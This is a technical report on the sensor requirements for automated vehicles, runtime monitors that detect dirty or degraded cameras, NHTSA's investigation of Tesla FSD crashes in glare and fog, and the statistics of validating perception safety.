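Section 4(e) of the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026) requires a camera system "and two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail, so that the vehicle can avoid them while coming to a safe stop. The text doesn't mention Tesla, but Nowell points out in *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types* that Tesla's current cars don't meet this requirement, so the effect may be the same as a ban. A Senate committee adopted the text on 11 May 2026 and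 sent it to the budget committee, where it remained at the time of her article. A companion bill, A3968, has passed an Assembly committee, according to New Jersey 101.5's *Driverless Cars Could Soon Be Tested in New Jersey*.

Waymo objected to a proposed requirement for a human driver in every vehicle for three years, New Jersey 101.5 reports. The May text allows driverless operation after at least 50,000 miles of testing in the intended conditions and 50,000 miles on New Jersey roads with a driver on board, without a major incident that was the vehicle's fault.

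Waymo has driven 220 million driverless miles and Tesla 380,000, according to Carscoops (2026). This gap mainly means that much less is known about Tesla. Even if its 380,000 miles had passed without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury crash per 127,000 miles (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). A Waymo representative told New Jersey 101.5 that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and credited their object detection. That comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to lidar and radar, because Waymo's cars also differ from human-driven ones in their maps, software and choice of roads. Thirumalai himself told Fortune in 2025 that nobody can statistically compare Waymo's system with another, for lack of comparable safety metrics.

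Tests that change only the sensors are more informative. In RoboDriveVLM, the three sensor types together beat cameras alone in all six degraded conditions. In the artificial snow discussed earlier, a camera detector almost failed, while detectors that combined cameras and lidar lost little performance. These results come from research models and artificially altered data, but they agree with the physics, since radar hardly loses range in fog and lidar supplies its own light. They make Musk's word "unnecessary" hard to defend for a car that must drive itself in such conditions.

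They do not prove Dolgov's claim that camera systems reach a ceiling. In AAA's night test, a Tesla Model 3 avoided the pedestrian dummy in four of five runs, better than the Honda and the Chevrolet, so cameras can do well in plain darkness. But four good runs on a dry track are weak evidence of how cameras perform in fog or low sun. NHTSA has investigated how Tesla's system handles reduced visibility. Additional sensors don't prevent every miss either. Nascimento and colleagues cite reports that Waymo's cars failed to detect chains and poles.

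Tesla is right that counting sensors is a crude way to judge safety. A car with three types of sensor could still rely on a dirty camera if it combines their data poorly. Section 4(e) covers camera failure but does not mention slush that blocks all three. Judging by results is also difficult in practice, because dangerous combinations such as low sun, a worn windscreen and a pedestrian in the road are rare. A trial of 50,000 miles might include none of them, whereas an inspector can check in minutes whether a car has radar. Covering the cameras on a closed track and checking whether the car can still avoid an obstacle while it stops would test the bill's requirement more directly.

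## Detecting a degraded sensor while driving

A car with a blocked camera can switch to its radar, wash the glass or slow down, but only after it detects the blockage. Detection is the task of a runtime monitor, software that checks during the drive whether the car can still rely on its sensors and perception. Images taken through a smeared windscreen still look ordinary, so the monitor has to infer the problem from indirect signs. It can examine the image itself, and it can also use the signs that Aslam and colleagues take from a survey of robot perception: resemblance to situations in which perception failed before, contradictions between outputs, and uncertainty in the network.

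### Checking the image for dirt and blur

An image-quality monitor divides the camera image into tiles and measures, for example, how much neighbouring pixels differ in each tile, because dirt and blur reduce these differences. A soiling classifier instead uses a small neural network, trained on photographs in which people have outlined the dirt, to label each tile as clean, transparent or opaque. The output is a map of the affected tiles, which software often condenses into one figure, such as "5 per cent blocked".

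The share of the image that is blocked can be misleading. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains 144 tiles of 120 by 120 pixels, so one blocked tile covers only 0.7 per cent of it. If the camera's view is 100 degrees wide, a pedestrian 40 metres away is about 48 pixels tall, and one blocked tile can hide her completely. The same blocked tile over the sky would be harmless, so a good monitor gives more weight to the tiles that cover the car's path.

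A blank wall or a snowy field also has little contrast, but it moves through the image as the car drives, while dirt stays in the same place. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car covers 300 metres in ten seconds, so a tile that stays blurred for that long while the scenery changes is probably dirty. This check is slow, and it doesn't work until the car is moving, so it can't detect mud that collected on the sensor while the car was parked beside a road overnight before the car sets off.

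Fog and a dirty film on the windscreen are easier to tell apart, because the road just in front of the car stays visible in fog but not through the film. The car needs to distinguish them because washing the windscreen doesn't help in fog.

The main weakness of checking image quality is that it does not measure how well the detector works. In the Ingolstadt test hall, the camera image had its highest overall contrast in daytime fog, when the detector did badly. A soiling classifier is also a learned function, so it may miss a kind of dirt that was not in its training photographs.

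### Comparing two sensors

Aslam and colleagues built a monitor that compares the object list from a camera network with the one from a lidar network. It uses the car's speed, steering angle and acceleration to calculate a zone around the car that extends in the direction of travel. It ignores objects outside this zone, which is sensible because a disagreement about a parked car far off to the side shouldn't trigger an emergency response. Inside the zone, it checks whether the two lists agree within set limits and outputs either "valid" or "not valid". The researchers require at least two different sources of sensor data to consistently detect the objects in the zone.

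The two sensors do not deliver their data at the same moment. If the gap is 50 milliseconds, a car at 30 m/s moves 1.5 metres between the two lists. The monitor has to correct for this, or it will report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

A more serious problem is that the monitor raises no alarm when both sensors miss the same pedestrian, because their outputs agree. In the earlier fog example, a camera missed 20 per cent of pedestrians and a radar 30 per cent, independently of each other. Out of 100 pedestrians, both sensors detect 56, only one sensor detects 38, and neither detects 6. The monitor raises an alarm for the 38 but not for the 6, where it is needed most. If slush covers both sensors, they both miss more pedestrians, and the number of alarms may even fall.

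Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor on a model car in a laboratory, using prepared scenarios and a qualitative evaluation. The test demonstrates the principle, but it did not measure how often the monitor would miss a degraded sensor or raise a false alarm on real roads. A car that has only cameras can use a similar check where their views overlap. This would reveal a leaf on one lens, but it could miss the effects of fog and low sun, which affect neighbouring cameras in much the same way.

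### Comparing with a map or earlier images

A map can supply the reference that a single camera lacks. The monitor takes the car's position and a stored list of signs, poles and lane markings, works out which of them should be in view, and compares them with the camera's detections. Suppose a camera normally detects 95 per cent of the signs along a road, but over the last kilometre it has detected only 11 out of 20. If misses are independent, a healthy camera would do this badly less than once in a million times. (They aren't fully independent, because one lorry can hide several signs.)

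The distance at which the camera first detects each sign is even more useful. If that distance was typically 120 metres and is now 60, the car has a rough measure of how far ahead the camera can see. But signs are large, reflective and easy to recognise, so the camera may stop detecting a pedestrian in a dark coat long before it stops detecting signs. Roadworks and snow can also make the map wrong while the camera is working properly.

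Past failures can be stored in the same way. If cameras repeatedly lose the lane markings on a westbound bend in the evening, the next car can slow down before it gets there. The car can also anticipate some glare by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and its own heading.

Without a map, the monitor can compare each image with the ones before it. A car that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago should still be there unless it turned off or something moved in front of it. If it vanishes from the object list for no such reason, the perception has probably failed. This method can catch a sudden loss, but it can't catch an object that the network never detected, because there is no earlier detection to compare with. It also misses a windscreen that gets hazier over several years, because each image closely matches the previous one.

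### Uncertainty and unfamiliar images

Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several networks for the same task and giving them all the same image. Another method takes less computation: it runs one network several times with different parts randomly switched off. The monitor then calculates the spread of the scores, usually as a standard deviation.

In a hypothetical system, five networks score a possible pedestrian, and the monitor raises an alarm if the standard deviation exceeds 0.15:

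| Windscreen | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.92, 0.90, 0.93, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | No |
| Smeared | 0.70, 0.62, 0.58, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Badly smeared | 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | No |

The alarm, which responds to disagreement among the five networks, starts when the windscreen gets dirty but stops when the windscreen gets dirtier, because all five networks then miss the person. The detectors in the NIST simulation also gave matching but wrong results for the altered stop sign.

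Another approach is to predict the detector's overall performance. Aslam and colleagues mention a system for mobile robots that estimates the detector's mean average precision from a sliding window of recent images, without knowing which objects are actually present. This avoids the problem that objects the detector misses have no score, but the estimate again depends on what the system learned from examples.

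A detector of unfamiliar inputs asks a different question, namely whether the image resembles the training data at all. Its input is usually a set of values from inside the network. For each value x, the developers know the average μ and the standard deviation σ over the training images, and the monitor adds up the squared differences:

D = sum of ((x − μ) / σ)²

Suppose there are only two such values, with averages of 40 and 12 and standard deviations of 5 and 2. An image taken through a dirty windscreen gives 25 and 15, so D = 3² + 1.5² = 11.25. If the two values are independent and normally distributed, only 1 per cent of training images have a D above 9.2. A monitor with this limit therefore raises an alarm for the dirty-windscreen image. Real networks have hundreds of values that depend on one another, which makes the calculation longer but doesn't change the idea.

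An unfamiliar image may be harmless. A bus in a colour that never appeared in training could trigger the alarm even though the network detects it easily. It is worse when the network fails in familiar conditions, because the monitor raises no alarm. If the training data contained plenty of low sun, for example, the monitor would not flag it even if the network missed 40 per cent of pedestrians in that light. Aslam and colleagues separate the two tasks into a situation monitor, which checks whether the car is in circumstances that its developers considered, and a function monitor, which checks whether the perception is behaving correctly.

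### Ten false alarms for one real one

A monitor can fail to report that a sensor has degraded (a missed alarm) or report a problem when the sensor is good enough (a false alarm). As with a detector's threshold, making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed alarms but adds false ones.

False alarms dominate more easily than one might expect, because serious degradation is rare. Suppose it affects one minute of driving in a thousand. Over 100,000 minutes, which is about an hour a day for four and a half years, a monitor with two possible settings would give these results:

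| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of degraded minutes detected | 95% | 80% |
| Share of good minutes with a false alarm | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real alarms | 95 | 80 |
| Missed alarms | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |

With the sensitive setting, fewer than one alarm in eleven is real, and a driver may reasonably start to ignore the alarms. The cautious setting is much less annoying but misses four times as many degraded minutes. Adding monitors doesn't remove this trade-off between false alarms and missed degradation. If five independent monitors each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of good minutes, and any one of them is enough to warn the driver, the combined false-alarm rate is almost 5 per cent.

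A monitor can also wait until several images in a row show the problem. This removes many brief false alarms but delays detection, and the vehicle may have little time to spare.

### Two seconds at 30 m/s

At 30 m/s, a warning 2 seconds before impact leaves 60 metres. Full braking at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres, so a driver who braked instantly would just avoid a stationary obstacle. Nobody brakes instantly, and every tenth of a second of reaction uses up another 3 metres:

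| Reaction time | Left for braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 45 m | 48 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 74 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 92 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | 108 km/h |

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 101 metres in total to stop, so the warning has to come at least 3.4 seconds before impact. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it has to come 4.5 seconds before. If the driver first needs 4 seconds to look up from a phone and understand the situation, the warning has to come almost 6 seconds before impact even on a dry road. Swerving may need less distance than braking, but only if the next lane is free.

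A driver has more time to react if the obstacle is a moving car. When the car ahead travels at 20 m/s, the gap closes at 10 m/s, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds still hits it, with a speed difference of about 16 km/h.

These numbers are based on treating the warning as a collision warning, which needs an obstacle to warn about. A warning about poor visibility has the great advantage of not needing one, so it can come when the fog begins, perhaps half a minute before the car reaches a stationary vehicle inside it. If it comes only 2 seconds before the impact, nearly all of that time is lost.

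### What the car can do after an alarm

The mildest fallback is to slow down. If the camera detects pedestrians only within 50 metres, the road is wet and the car responds in half a second, its highest safe speed is 20 m/s (72 km/h). At that speed, it travels 10 metres before responding and 40 while braking. On a motorway, however, a car behind still travelling at 108 km/h closes in on it at 36 km/h. The estimate of 50 metres also has to be right, and it is subject to all the blind spots described above.

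The car can also continue with its remaining sensors, as some of the production cars in the Virginia Tech tests did. Without a backup, it should ideally leave larger gaps and avoid changing lanes.

When a sensor degrades, driver assistance usually hands control back to the driver, who may not be ready. If the steering assistance ends in a bend with a radius of 500 metres and the car carries straight on at 30 m/s, it is 0.9 metres off its path after one second and 3.6 metres, a full lane width, after two. A low sun may also dazzle both the camera and the driver, so the car hands over when the driver sees badly too.

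A car without a driver needs a minimal risk condition, normally a stop. Braking gently at 3 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 10 seconds and 150 metres, and pulling over to the hard shoulder in that time requires the same perception that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Stopping in the lane is simpler but often more dangerous. In fog, the driver behind may not see the stopped car until it is 50 metres away. At 30 m/s, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds covers 45 of those metres before braking, and on a wet road hits the stopped car at about 105 km/h.

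Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, reports a fatal crash in Florida after a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4. According to Tesla's data, driver assistance was engaged, but state troopers couldn't say why the car stopped. Nothing published connects the stop to poor visibility or a fallback, so the crash is evidence only of the danger of a stationary car in a motorway lane.

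Tesla has also introduced a handover in the opposite direction, from driver to car. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* describes a September 2026 update that lets the system take control when a collision is imminent and automatic braking may not be enough. It can also take over when it detects a heavily distracted driver. The feature uses the same camera-based software as normal assisted driving, so glare or fog that hides an obstacle could also keep it from intervening. Tesla has not published how it will handle false alarms, which matter more here than with a warning light because the car may steer.

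### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public record of a runtime monitor whose reliability is in question concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver must supervise it at all times. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver. Tesla delivered this system to new and existing cars as a software update.

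On 17 October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation with the number PE24031. The opening summary, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Between these dates the case grew and its focus narrowed:

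| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9 |
| Fatal crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged problem | The system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The monitor does not detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |

The new wording focuses on the monitor. The vehicle count is the number of vehicles equipped with FSD, not the number that have had a problem. It rose partly because the 2025 and 2026 model years were added.

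The closing summary of NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD again did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that compares successive images may catch the loss of a tracked vehicle, but it cannot catch a vehicle that FSD never detected.

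These statements concern particular crashes, and the general claim that the monitor is defective remains an allegation. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" but has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade to an engineering analysis means the agency has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real and significant.

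The monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from nine crashes, either. If the monitor warned a driver in time and the driver braked, there was no crash and the case never reached NHTSA. The file therefore consists mostly of failures, however good or bad the monitor is overall. The true number of crashes may also be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently finding all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

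### An update that might have affected three

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under a standing federal order on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA discussed the crashes with Tesla. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

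"Affected" could mean only that the driver would have received an earlier warning, which might not have prevented the crash. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, it would not have changed the other six. Tesla's analysis is the only public estimate.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the engineering analysis of the same name, extends the concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The evidence on the updated version seems thinner, since the agency states that it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It plans to find out, and to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related and are not among the nine.

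### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests for information. They are not findings, but they are a good list of what anyone would need to know to judge a monitor for degraded sensors.

The agency wants the delays broken down step by step. For each condition that FSD recognises before it hands control to the driver, Tesla has to state the time:

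- from when the obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection to the driver alert
- from the alert to disengagement

It must also describe any braking or steering during this process, and name the conditions that the system cannot recognise. Another request is for the distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Comparing these distances with the delays would show whether a warning can come early enough at a given speed. In the example at 30 m/s, a car whose system needed 2 seconds to recognise fog and another second to issue the alert would travel 90 metres before the driver began to react.

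The agency requests the decision thresholds and the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust. A separate request covers every public update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including any trade-off with missed detections. That trade-off matters because a maker that responds to complaints about needless braking could easily make the monitor less sensitive in fog.

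The letter also mentions a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers. The change could be defensible, since people learn to ignore a loud alarm that is usually false. But drivers will notice a silent message only if they look at the screen, and those who most need the warning are the ones who aren't paying attention.

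For each crash, the agency requests the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. To put the crashes in proportion, it also asks for the miles driven each month with and without FSD. The details requested for each crash do not include the condition of the windscreen, even though a car with a pitted windscreen may need an earlier warning than the same model with a new one.

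### Tesla's position

Tesla says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, so in its view the driver is the fallback. A driver who watches the road can see thick fog without an alert, but may not realize that glare has impaired the camera. A sun visor may keep the driver's own view clear, and the car's smooth driving up to that moment gives no sign of a problem. NHTSA wrote in its letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

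The agency also questions whether Tesla has made the driver's duty clear. It lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. They include Tesla's post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If owners believe these statements, they have little reason to take over when the view gets worse.

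Tesla checks the driver's attention mainly with a camera in the cabin. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Low sun can therefore lead to a common-cause failure that includes the driver, because it can dazzle the forward cameras and also prompt the driver to put on sunglasses, which can disable the attention check when the driver is supposed to compensate for the cameras.

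In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. Tesla has not published a technical description, and NHTSA has now requested one, along with test results and a list of the cars that use the technique. If the term means that the network receives raw pixel values instead of a processed picture, it could well help, because image processing can discard small differences in very bright or dark areas. But it could not restore saturated pixels or remove the noise from stray light, so Tesla's claim is hard to believe without measurements. It would also do little for fog or dust, which were involved in some of the crashes.

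Tesla's reasons for dropping radar are also part of the dispute. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk as saying that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. In messages that Fred Lambert published on Electrek, Musk conceded that cameras with a high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. He expected pure vision to be safer than vision with the ordinary radar then available. A poor radar can cause false braking if the software combines the data badly, but without radar the car loses an independent reference that could reveal when fog has shortened the cameras' range.

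NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over earlier. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis of situations that cameras alone miss, but this is speculation based on the title. The agency says only that the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

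Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, though the deadline could be extended. A Digital Trends overview published after a crash in mid-October lists no outcome for the engineering analysis, and news coverage up to early December reported no published answer, recall or closure. Tesla may nevertheless have replied. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were either completely redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction, so the measured delays and false-alarm rates may stay confidential even after NHTSA receives them.

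## Defining when a system still meets its safety requirements

A runtime monitor may detect that dirt on the windscreen has cut a camera's range by a third. Whether the car can keep driving depends on how much range it needs and how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, and the maker has to set both limits in advance.

For conventional vehicle electronics, the usual limit is each part's specification, such as the data sheet of a wheel-speed sensor. A camera with a neural network can be unsafe even when every part is within specification. Suppose the windscreen, lens and camera chip may each lose up to 20 per cent of the image contrast before they count as defective. If each has lost 19 per cent, all three are within specification, but the image keeps only 0.81³, or 53 per cent, of its contrast. A network that the maker tested only down to 70 per cent may miss pedestrians in that image.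 A part can also be outside its specification and do no harm, such as a windscreen with a deep scratch where the camera's image shows only sky.

A complete specification for the network itself is hardly possible, as Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) also argue in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*. A good benchmark score cannot replace such a specification. Gauerhof (2024) points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method in a comparison may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

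### What a requirement can limit

The maker could set a minimum performance for each condition, for example that the camera detects 99 per cent of pedestrians at 40 metres in separate tests in rain, at night, and behind glass with a set amount of dirt. This reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. But it covers only the listed conditions, and a system that passes the rain and night tests may still fail on a rainy night. It also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs.

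An average risk over all driving takes into account how often each driving condition occurs. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) reports that current limits for the remaining risk rely heavily on average fatalities or crashes per mile or hour. Such an average is closely related to total harm, but it allows good performance on clear days to make up for bad performance in fog, so people who drive, walk or cycle in fog bear more of the risk.

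A limit on permitted conditions could prevent automated driving in fog, for instance by banning it when visibility is below 80 metres. This works only if the car can measure visibility. For dirt, it isn't obvious what to measure, because a leaf and a film of dust that cover the same area have different effects. Such a limit also sets no standard for driving in the conditions it permits.

The maker can also require the car to respond to detected degradation within a set time by washing a blocked camera, slowing down or stopping. ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions and handing over authority among its measures for reducing risk. But this requirement doesn't cover degradation that the monitor misses, so a car whose monitor never raised an alarm would technically meet it.

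These requirements have different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them. A car could have an overall risk limit, a minimum performance in every permitted condition, and a deadline for leaving conditions that are not permitted.

### A fleet within the limit and a car five times over it

The numbers in this example are invented. The limit for a fleet of driverless cars is 1 dangerous miss per 10 million km. With clean sensors the rate is 0.5 per 10 million km, and with dirty ones it is 5. If f is the share of distance that the cars drive with dirty sensors, the average is:

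rate = 0.5 × (1 − f) + 5 × f

| Share of distance with dirty sensors | Dangerous misses per 10 million km |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.73 |
| 11% | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.63 |
| 100% | 5 |

The fleet meets the limit as long as its sensors are dirty for no more than about 11 per cent of the distance driven. A car whose sensors are always dirty, perhaps because it works on a building site, exceeds the limit fivefold. The fleet average is the same whether every car has dirty sensors for 11 per cent of its distance or 11 cars in 100 always have them, but in the second case the same passengers face the higher risk every day. The average also varies by market, so identical cars could meet the limit in a dry region, where their sensors are dirty 5 per cent of the time, and exceed it in a snowy region, where they are dirty 25 per cent of the time.

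Now suppose the cars have a monitor that safely stops 90 per cent of dirty driving. Of every 10 million km that customers intend to drive, 8.89 million are clean and 1.11 million are dirty, and the monitor prevents 1 million of the dirty ones. The expected number of dangerous misses is 0.44 from clean driving plus 0.06 from the remaining dirty driving, or 0.5 in total, so the average returns to the value for clean sensors.

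Counting intended kilometres makes this look slightly better than it is, because the rate per 10 million km actually driven is 0.56. The difference is much larger for the car that is always dirty. It has 0.5 dangerous misses per 10 million km of intended driving, but only because nine-tenths of that driving no longer happens. Per 10 million km actually driven, its rate is still 5. A limit on dangerous misses per intended kilometre therefore needs a second limit on misses per kilometre driven.

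The example assumes that sensors are either clean or dirty, that both rates are known and constant, and that the monitor never stops a clean car. It also assumes that stops carry no risk. If each stop replaces 50 km of dirty driving, avoiding 1 million km of it takes 20,000 stops. Those stops prevent 0.5 dangerous misses, so the benefit disappears if one stop in 40,000 leads to an equally dangerous event. A stop in a live motorway lane could well be riskier than that.

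Another assumption is that the dirty driving the monitor overlooks is no more dangerous than the rest. This assumption matters less here because, even if the overlooked driving had 20 dangerous misses per 10 million km instead of 5, the average would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, which is still within the limit.

### Thirty million kilometres without an event

The maker also has to show that its cars meet the limit. If the true rate is exactly 1 per 10 million km, the chance of driving d kilometres without a dangerous miss is exp(−d / 10,000,000). This chance falls to 5 per cent at about 30 million km, so the cars must drive that far without a dangerous miss for the maker to have 95 per cent confidence that they meet the limit. A hundred test cars that each cover 100,000 km a year would need three years.

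Many good systems would fail this test. A car that has dangerous misses at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million km without one, and a car at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. A test plan that allows one dangerous miss needs 47 million km.

These distances apply to each condition separately. The maker needs another 30 million km with dirty sensors to show that the rate is also below 1 in that condition, and the same again for fog, low sun and every combination that matters. If sensors are dirty for 5 per cent of ordinary driving, collecting those 30 million km takes 600 million km in total. Retraining the network may reset the count to zero. Berk and colleagues list the mathematical treatment of system changes as an unsolved problem.

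Passing a test is weaker evidence that a system meets the limit than many engineers assume. In their 2017 work on test design, Berk and colleagues calculate what happens if only 20 per cent of candidate systems meet the limit. Of 100 candidates, 20 meet it, and if half of these pass the test, 10 are approved correctly. Of the 80 that do not meet it, up to 5 per cent, or 4 systems, pass by luck. So up to 4 of the 14 approved systems, almost 30 per cent, do not meet the limit, even though the test has "95 per cent confidence".

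Berk and colleagues prefer Bayesian statistics, which start from an assumption about the error rate (the prior) and update it with the test results. For a limit of 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour, their method requires 19.2 million error-free hours, while the conventional test requires 30 million. The difference comes entirely from the prior. With another common prior, their method also requires 30 million, so a maker should not treat the 10.8 million hours as a saving. Both methods require the maker to set the test length beforehand, because stopping when the results look good biases them.

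The test must include each kind of weather in its usual proportion. In the example by Berk and colleagues, 5 per cent of the driving is in snow, or 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours. If no error occurs, the test supports the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour averaged over all weather. By the same formula, the 960,000 hours in snow support a limit of only 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 20 times as high. A car could therefore pass the test without showing that it meets the 10⁻⁷ limit in snow.

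### Three sensors and forty hours

Redundant sensors might shorten the test. Berk and colleagues calculate the effect for three identical sensors that cover the same area, with software that follows the majority. The system makes an error only if at least two sensors are wrong in the same measurement cycle of 0.05 seconds. If the errors are independent, each sensor can make an error every 20 hours and the system still stays within 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. Engineers can demonstrate such a modest requirement in 40 error-free hours:

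| When one sensor is wrong, a given second sensor is also wrong | Error-free test time |
|---|---|
| Only by coincidence | 40 hours |
| In 1 of 10,000 cases | 5,900 hours |
| Always | 19.2 million hours |

The calculation is extremely sensitive to shared errors. If each sensor has an error rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a given second sensor is also wrong in 1 of every 100,000 cases where the first is wrong, the system's error rate is about seven million times as high as with independent errors. A low sun or a splash of slush could easily cause sensors to be wrong together more often than 1 in 100,000 cases.

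Berk and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to demonstrate the low dependence, and they expect this to take more testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a second sensor shares at most 1 in 10,000 of the first one's errors, engineers need about 30,000 errors, none of them shared. By their figures, three sensors that just meet the requirement for this degree of dependence produce about one error per 1,000 hours between them, so collecting 30,000 errors takes 30 million hours. Testing the complete system directly would take just as long, so ordinary driving alone can't shorten the testing. Makers also need other evidence of independence, such as track tests that deliberately provoke errors.

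In 2018, Berk and colleagues extended the approach to sensors of different types, which they expect to depend on each other weakly at most. They take a hypothetical limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure civil aviation uses for catastrophic accidents. Demonstrating directly that a system meets this limit would take about 2 billion hours, a problem known in German as the *Absicherungsfalle*, or approval trap. If two of three independent sensors have to confirm an object, and only errors that last half a second count, each sensor may have an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, which engineers can demonstrate in roughly 1,000 hours.

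Dirt or darkness can remove the redundancy this result depends on. Berk and colleagues give a soiled lidar and a camera at night as examples. They suggest restricting the function in these conditions, counteracting them with cleaning or lighting, or recalculating the result with, for example, three sensors for 80 per cent of the time and two for the other 20 per cent.

If a dirty sensor leaves only two working and both must still confirm every object, the system misses any object that either one misses. At the permitted 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour for each sensor, the system misses objects at a rate of 3 × 10⁻³ per hour while the third sensor is dirty. If that is a fifth of the time, the average over all driving is 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 600,000 times the limit. Accepting an object from a single sensor would prevent most of these misses but would let every phantom through. To stay within the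 limit under the two-sensor rule, each sensor would need an error rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take almost 800 million hours to demonstrate. This brings back most of the approval trap, so cleaning the dirty sensor or restricting the function is far more practical.

Berk and colleagues also use redundancy to estimate error rates from customers' cars, where nobody has recorded which objects were really there. Suppose a radar detects 800 pedestrians and the camera detects 720 of them. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the camera detects 90 per cent of all pedestrians, whatever their total number. The full method handles more sensors and also estimates how often they report phantoms. It is attractive for studying wear because many customers' cars have dirty or ageing sensors.

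But suppose there were 1,000 pedestrians and, because of slush on both sensors, the camera detected only 80 of the 200 that the radar missed. The camera's true detection rate is then 80 per cent, while the estimate is still 90 per cent, so the camera misses twice as many pedestrians as the maker believes. Berk and colleagues can include dependence in their model, but they stress that the estimates are correct only if the model describes the dependence adequately. The maker doesn't know how dirt and weather make the sensors' errors depend on each other.

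### From thirty camera problems to a requirement

Setting a minimum performance for each condition requires a list of conditions. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* identifies 30 factors that can disturb a car's camera. It also simulates an obstructed view and a distorting windscreen, separately and together, and finds that the combined loss of detection performance differs from the sum of the separate losses. The list therefore needs to include combinations of factors as well as single ones.

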